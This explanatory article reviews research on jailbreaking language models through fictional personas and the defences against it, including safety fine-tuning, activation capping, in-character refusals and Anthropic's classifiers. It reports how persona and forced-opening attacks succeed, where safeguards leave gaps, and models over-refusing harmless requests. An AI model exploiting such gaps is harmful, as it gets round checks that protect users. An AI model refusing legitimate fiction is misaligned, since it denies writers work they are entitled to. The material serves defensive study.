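Suppose the safe character starts with a probability of 10 per cent. It would give a certain answer 80 per cent of the time, while other characters would give it 20 per cent of the time. That answer raises the safe character's probability to about 31 per cent. An answer about the capital of France would leave it near 10 per cent, because almost every character would give the same one.

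Qwen3-Max answered the questions as the safe character, graded its own answers, and rewrote any that scored too low. It also turned the questionnaire items into everyday situations. For example, an item about making friends easily became a question about attending a neighbourhood event without knowing anyone. The researchers also added 240 harmful requests that the character refuses for reasons of its own, such as respect for human dignity.

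Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate these answers. The training examples don't include the profile, so the model has to learn the character from the answers. One 4-billion-parameter model needed less than five minutes of training on a single graphics card.

### What the safe character resisted

Pang and colleagues trained six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four were base models, and two were "Instruct" models that had already learned to behave as assistants. For comparison, they trained the same models on a similar amount of text made up of ordinary conversations and plain refusals to the same 240 requests.

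The first three columns of figures show the average attack success rate over five sets of requests, some inside jailbreak templates. For the last three columns, the researchers used three sets without templates and forced the answer to begin with a phrase of agreement.

| Model | Before | Plain refusals | Safe role | Before, forced opening | Plain refusals, forced opening | Safe role, forced opening |
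|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.5% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 75.9% | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.6% | 14.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| LRC-4B | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 24.7% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 22.5% | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% |

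The best evidence that the safe character affects more than the first few words comes from tests with a forced opening. In these tests, each of the four base models gave at most half as many harmful answers after training on the safe character as after training on plain refusals. The advantage extended to kinds of harm that the training had not covered. After safe-character training, the attack's success rate against Qwen 2.5 3B on new kinds of harm was 55 per cent of its rate on familiar ones, compared with 86 per cent after training on plain refusals.

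The results are weaker for the two Instruct models, which are more relevant to the chatbots people use. Plain refusals protected both models better on the ordinary tests. With a forced opening, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct became less safe than before any extra training. On jailbreak templates from Shen and colleagues' collection, Qwen 3 4B Instruct gave harmful answers to 7.2 per cent of requests both before and after safe-role training.

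Pang and colleagues suggest that a model trained as an assistant already has a character, which the new one has to replace. Another personality test, given to Qwen 3 4B Instruct, supports this. The researchers measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the five possible answers, with lower scores meaning a more settled personality. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.91 after the training, which seems to have unsettled the old character without fully replacing it.

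Average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little, by between −0.2 and +1.3 points. Excessive caution was a bigger problem. Llama fully answered only 54 per cent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, though this was more than the 30 per cent it answered after training on plain refusals. When the researchers left out the everyday situations, Gemma fully answered 9.6 per cent of the harmless questions instead of 42 per cent, while its attack success rate fell by about one point.

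Training worked better than describing the safe character in a system prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. On LRC-4B, the description reduced the average attack success rate from 37.2 to 33 per cent, while the rate after training was 18.8 per cent.

However, Pang and colleagues never asked the trained models to play other characters for ordinary users. If the safe character persists under every role, the model might play Voldemort as too polite, but if the role replaces it, the model may also lose the safe character's values. The jailbreak templates probably include some personas, but the results don't show how much of the protection applies to them.

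### Comparing the methods

| | SaRFT | Persona-invariant alignment | Safe-role internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training holds constant | The original model's behaviour on risky role-play examples | The response to a harmful request, with or without a persona | The values of one default character |
| Test on unseen characters | None, except for the persona in one stock jailbreak | Yes, with personality types developed against another model | None, except for any personas in stock jailbreaks |
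| Test against an attacker who adapts to the defence | None reported | None reported after training | None reported |
| Cost in role fidelity | Almost none with full training, some with LoRA | Very small on average | Not measured |
| Size of models | 7 to 9 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion | 2 to 8 billion |

Persona-invariant alignment has the best evidence as a defence against fictional-character jailbreaks, because Li and colleagues tested it against unfamiliar personas and also measured role-playing ability. SaRFT is more useful to a company that wants to fine-tune a model for a particular character. Safe-role internalisation might suit a developer turning a base model into an assistant, but its results give little reason to add it to an existing assistant.

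The percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Each team chose its own requests, and Zhao and colleagues counted explicit refusals, while the other two teams used classifiers to identify harmful answers. Neither of the later teams compared its method with SaRFT or the other's.

Small differences within each study may also be unreliable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly even after seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning. The consistency loss's two-point gain on Llama could disappear in another training run, but the fall from 60 to 5 per cent on Qwen is much too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

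All the results for these methods come from the teams that designed them, and those teams trained only open models far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models may be better at separating a character's voice from the decision whether to help, or they may be better at imitating the character's conduct.

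## What can be done without retraining, and what does it cost fiction?

Companies can make in-character answers safer without retraining a model by limiting its internal activity, adding text to its prompt or checking the conversation with a separate program. The checking programs have the strongest results, but Anthropic has tested its own only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other methods apply to more kinds of harm but stop a smaller share of harmful answers. Any of these methods can spoil a legitimate fictional villain, especially if the method reacts to the character rather than to what the character says.

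### Keeping the model near the Assistant

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed along with the Assistant Axis, works while the model is writing. At each step the model has a position on the axis, which is lower the further it is from the Assistant. Capping sets a minimum position, τ:

New activations = h − v × min(position − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose the minimum position along v is 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes, but if it is at 3, the formula adds 2 units of v to bring it up to 5. Ordinary steering pushes every answer by the same amount, including those that were never a problem.

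To choose the minimum, the researchers measured positions in 912,000 answers, some from the Assistant and some from other roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability and was close to the Assistant's average position. They had to apply the minimum at several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

The nearly 60 per cent fall in harmful answers came with no loss of performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But a 60 per cent cut would still leave roughly 26 to 35 per cent of persona jailbreaks successful, far above the rate for the same questions without a persona. The researchers also seem to have picked the best settings using the same tests they report, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new jailbreaks.

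Capping doesn't stop role-play altogether. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation in which Qwen acted as a broker of insider information, the capped model still took the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

None of the four ability tests involves fiction, though, and there is some reason to expect that capping would make it worse. In the researchers' simulated conversations, models mostly stayed near the Assistant when they helped with writing, but requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, were among the messages that moved them away. Capping might therefore have little effect on editing a chapter but make an unusual narrator blander. It would also restrict an angel about as much as a demon, because both are similarly far from the Assistant.

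Capping requires access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. The model's developer has that access, but Lu and colleagues tested capping only on open models that were behind the frontier even at the time. They describe using it in a commercial product as an open challenge.

### A villain who refuses like a villain

A character can also refuse a request in his own voice. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called Dual-Cycle Adversarial Self-Evolution, which changes only the prompt.

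The two cycles improve an attacker and a defender, both language models. The attacker writes requests that exploit a character's history and beliefs, and the defender answers in character. A judge model passes the answer only if it is both safe and faithful to the character. After a failure, the system writes a new rule for the defender and revises the answer until it passes. After a successful defence, the attacker changes its approach. The researchers ran this for up to 1,000 rounds.

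The process builds a collection of general safety rules, rules for each role and approved example answers. Under these role rules, a villain might refuse with mockery and a hero on grounds of honour. For each new request, a model selects the relevant rules, a search finds similar examples, and both go into the prompt with the character's profile.

Liao and colleagues define the value of an answer as a product:

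Value = safety × consistency with the character

Multiplying the safety and consistency scores keeps a high score on one from making up for a very low score on the other. In an invented example, a refusal in the Assistant's voice might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for consistency, which gives 0.2. A refusal in the villain's voice that scores 0.9 on both would get 0.81.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for an undetectable poison. Freddy Krueger jeers at the idea, says he isn't giving a chemistry lesson, and recommends claws instead. His answer is still violent, but it contains nothing that would help a poisoner. D'Artagnan, the hero of *The Three Musketeers*, calls poison a coward's weapon. The unassisted model gave a standard refusal in both roles.

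The table shows how scores changed when the researchers added the rules and examples to two large models.

| Model | Role-play score | Refusals, plain harmful requests | Refusals, cipher and code attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 24.6 → 35.4 | 96.1% → 97.4% | 62.5% → 78.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 → 35.6 | 97.2% → 97.8% | 79.6% → 84.0% |

The last column provides little evidence about fictional characters, because the attacks it covers disguise the request as a cipher or computer code. The paper lists a persona attack among its tests but gives no separate result for it.

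A smaller but more relevant test used 100 requests designed to exploit a persona, all from the attacker at its strongest, after 1,000 rounds. The unassisted model refused 62 of them, and the fully developed defender refused 76. With so few requests, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 27 percentage points. But refusals also rose at each stage of the defender's development, against both weaker and stronger attackers, so the improvement is probably real.

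The role-play scores rose mostly because of the examples. Without them, Kimi scored 26.5, not much above its starting score. As in the SaRFT tests, these scores reward overlap with reference answers, so the examples may partly have taught the models to write more like the references. The paper also reports much better scores than SaRFT's, but it compares very large models with fine-tuned ones of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

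Because the rules are in ordinary language, a company can move them to another model. Using the rules and examples developed with GPT-5.2, Kimi refused 70.2 per cent of the cipher and code attacks, which was more than it refused without them but less than it refused with its own collection.

However, other text in the prompt can outweigh the rules. A user can add pages of dialogue in which the villain helps with everything, and the model has to continue from all of it. Lu and colleagues cite research in which models drifted from a system-prompt persona within a few turns as their attention to that prompt weakened. Retrieving the rules again for each request may reduce this problem, but Liao and colleagues used benchmarks made up of single requests.

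### Continuing the story without a refusal

An older method, Narrator Mode, is meant to avoid refusals altogether. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed it in *RoleBreak* for characters who say things that don't fit them, such as a Beethoven who can write computer programs. The researchers treat such answers as a kind of jailbreak, although they need not be harmful.

They had found that training a character to refuse unsuitable questions only partly worked. One model's Beethoven refused to write a sorting program when asked in English but wrote it when asked in Chinese. He also explained plate tectonics. Refusals could also frustrate fans who asked an impossible question to see where the story would go.

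Narrator Mode first expands a short character description into an outline of the character's background, personality and way of dealing with the world. For each question, it then writes a small scene with gestures, feelings and surroundings as context for the answer. Finally, it checks the answer against the outline and the scene, and prompts for more if something doesn't fit.

In one test, a user asked a model playing the Hongwu Emperor, who founded China's Ming dynasty in 1368, about his aims as chairperson of the Organisation of African Unity in 1963. With an existing method called RoleFact, the emperor replied that his reign had ended centuries earlier. With Narrator Mode, he acknowledged the gap in time but compared the organisation's task with his own efforts to unify China.

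The researchers tested 50 characters with 1,013 questions and had GPT-4 score the answers. On GPT-3.5, Narrator Mode reduced out-of-character answers from 48 to 36 per cent and slightly raised the story coherence score, from 4.13 to 4.21 out of 5. RoleFact reduced out-of-character answers about as much, to 37 per cent, but lowered coherence to 3.36. The contrast was similar on Llama 3 8B.

These results are evidence that refusals can damage a story, but they don't show that Narrator Mode makes a model safer, because the study included no toxic characters and didn't measure harmful answers. A narrator could withhold a dangerous detail by having a guard burst in before the poisoner names the dose. But Narrator Mode is designed to invent circumstances that justify the character's answer to an awkward question, and its final check covers only the character and the plot. Given a harmful request,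 it might write the excuse that a jailbreaker would otherwise have to supply. A company using it for safety would have to add a check for harm.

### Checking the text, whoever is speaking

A separate classifier can apply the same rules to what the user asks and what the model writes, whether Claude is answering as itself or as Darth Vader. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's public account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of allowing help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most restricted chemical weapons.

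The first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic measured that small rise on an updated version, which it tested with synthetic attacks. Its announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the earlier prototype, which people spent thousands of hours attacking, refused too many harmless requests.

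Separate checks on input and output can miss a harmful answer written in coded language, because the answer may look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. To save compute, a lighter check screens exchanges first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

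In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It multiplies the protected model's activations by learned weights and adds them up to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score is high enough, a second language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

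The probe also averages its score over neighbouring words, so one alarming word is less likely to stop an answer. This should help with dialogue for villains, who may make many threats but give no instructions.

Paid testers tried to get each system to answer questions about these weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it worked on more than five of the eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

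| System | Added running cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4. The evidence on security is encouraging but rests on small numbers. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate. No jailbreak worked on all eight questions.

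Anthropic also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused 0.073 per cent of real traffic. Much of the drop therefore came before the new architecture. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The 0.05 per cent figure, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a December 2025 trial in which the classifiers ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never mention nerve agents, so someone writing a thriller about a chemical attack would probably be flagged more often. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, but they give no figures for fiction or role-play.

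The classifiers' narrow coverage matters more for most fictional-character jailbreaks. A classifier for these weapons will not stop a model playing a gangster from giving advice on fraud, or one playing Voldemort from explaining how to silence journalists. It would also miss most of the harms on which the character platforms studied by Wei and colleagues did worst. Anthropic can write a new constitution and train another classifier, as it did for dangerous chemistry in 2025, but it has to be able to state what counts as harmful, which is easier for a banned chemical than for manipulation.

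### What does a writer lose?

Fiction needs villains who frighten, tempt and deceive. If a murderer breaks character to explain a safety policy, the scene fails, even though the author wanted no information about murder. Yi and colleagues found that models tend to write schemers as bullies, and a defence that pulls every character towards the Assistant could make this worse. Readers of crime novels also learn from a plausible manipulator, for example how he isolates his victim and why she believes him.

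A working recipe for a poison is as dangerous coming from Voldemort as from a chemistry teacher, because a user can delete the dialogue and keep the recipe. If a fictional setting were enough to excuse the recipe, anyone could get it by adding a fictional character to the request.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most scenes don't need a usable recipe. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a poisoner boasts to her nephew. The poisoner can say that no doctor will suspect her and name arsenic, as real crime novels do. Her confidence and the nephew's fear make the scene work. The preparation and dose would add little for most readers but would be the useful part for a real poisoner. A defence that filters by content could block only those details, whereas one that filters by character might block the whole scene or, if the poisoner seemed like a harmless old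 lady, allow the recipe.

Some writers want technical accuracy and would lose something under this rule. The loss seems acceptable for weapons that could kill thousands of people, but it is harder to justify for lock picking, where the possible harm is smaller and many books already contain the information. A single threshold for all subjects would therefore be too strict for burglary or too lax for nerve agents.

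Developers can put such distinctions in writing. OpenAI's public Model Spec serves this purpose, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. A written rule lets novelists and critics see what a company intends and argue with it. But the model still has to follow the rule during a long scene, and a classifier has to recognise the same boundary.

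### Where judging the content isn't enough

Judging content works best when the harm lies in information that a user could extract from the story and use. With manipulation, the words that make a character convincing can also be the harmful content. A con man's speech to a widow could belong in a good novel, but a fraudster could also change the name and send it to a real widow. Removing the harmful part would ruin the scene. The user's purpose and the rest of the conversation then matter, for example whether the user is developing a plot or asking for 50 versions addressed to different people.

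The character may also be useful as one piece of evidence about whether an answer is unsafe. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang and colleagues traced unsafe answers to the combination of villain characters and particular user requests. Their method therefore adjusts the balance between safety and portrayal according to that combination, so a villain discussing the weather need not be treated like one discussing explosives. A two-stage classifier could do something similar by sending more of a villain's answers to the second check. If that check judged only the content, an innocent scene would take a little more computing but would not be refused. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues report testing this arrangement.

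Other harms depend on who is reading. In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, a user who was withdrawing from other people confided in Qwen, which replied, "I will be with you forever". The same line would be harmless in a romance. A check for dangerous information would not flag it, and even a careful judge who saw only that sentence could miss the danger. With activation capping, Qwen still offered support but encouraged the user to turn to other people.

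If a user who is thinking of suicide asks a model playing Freddy Krueger about poison, refusing in character would be wrong. The model would withhold the chemistry, but Freddy's mockery could still harm the user. The model should instead drop the role and speak plainly, even if that ruins the story.
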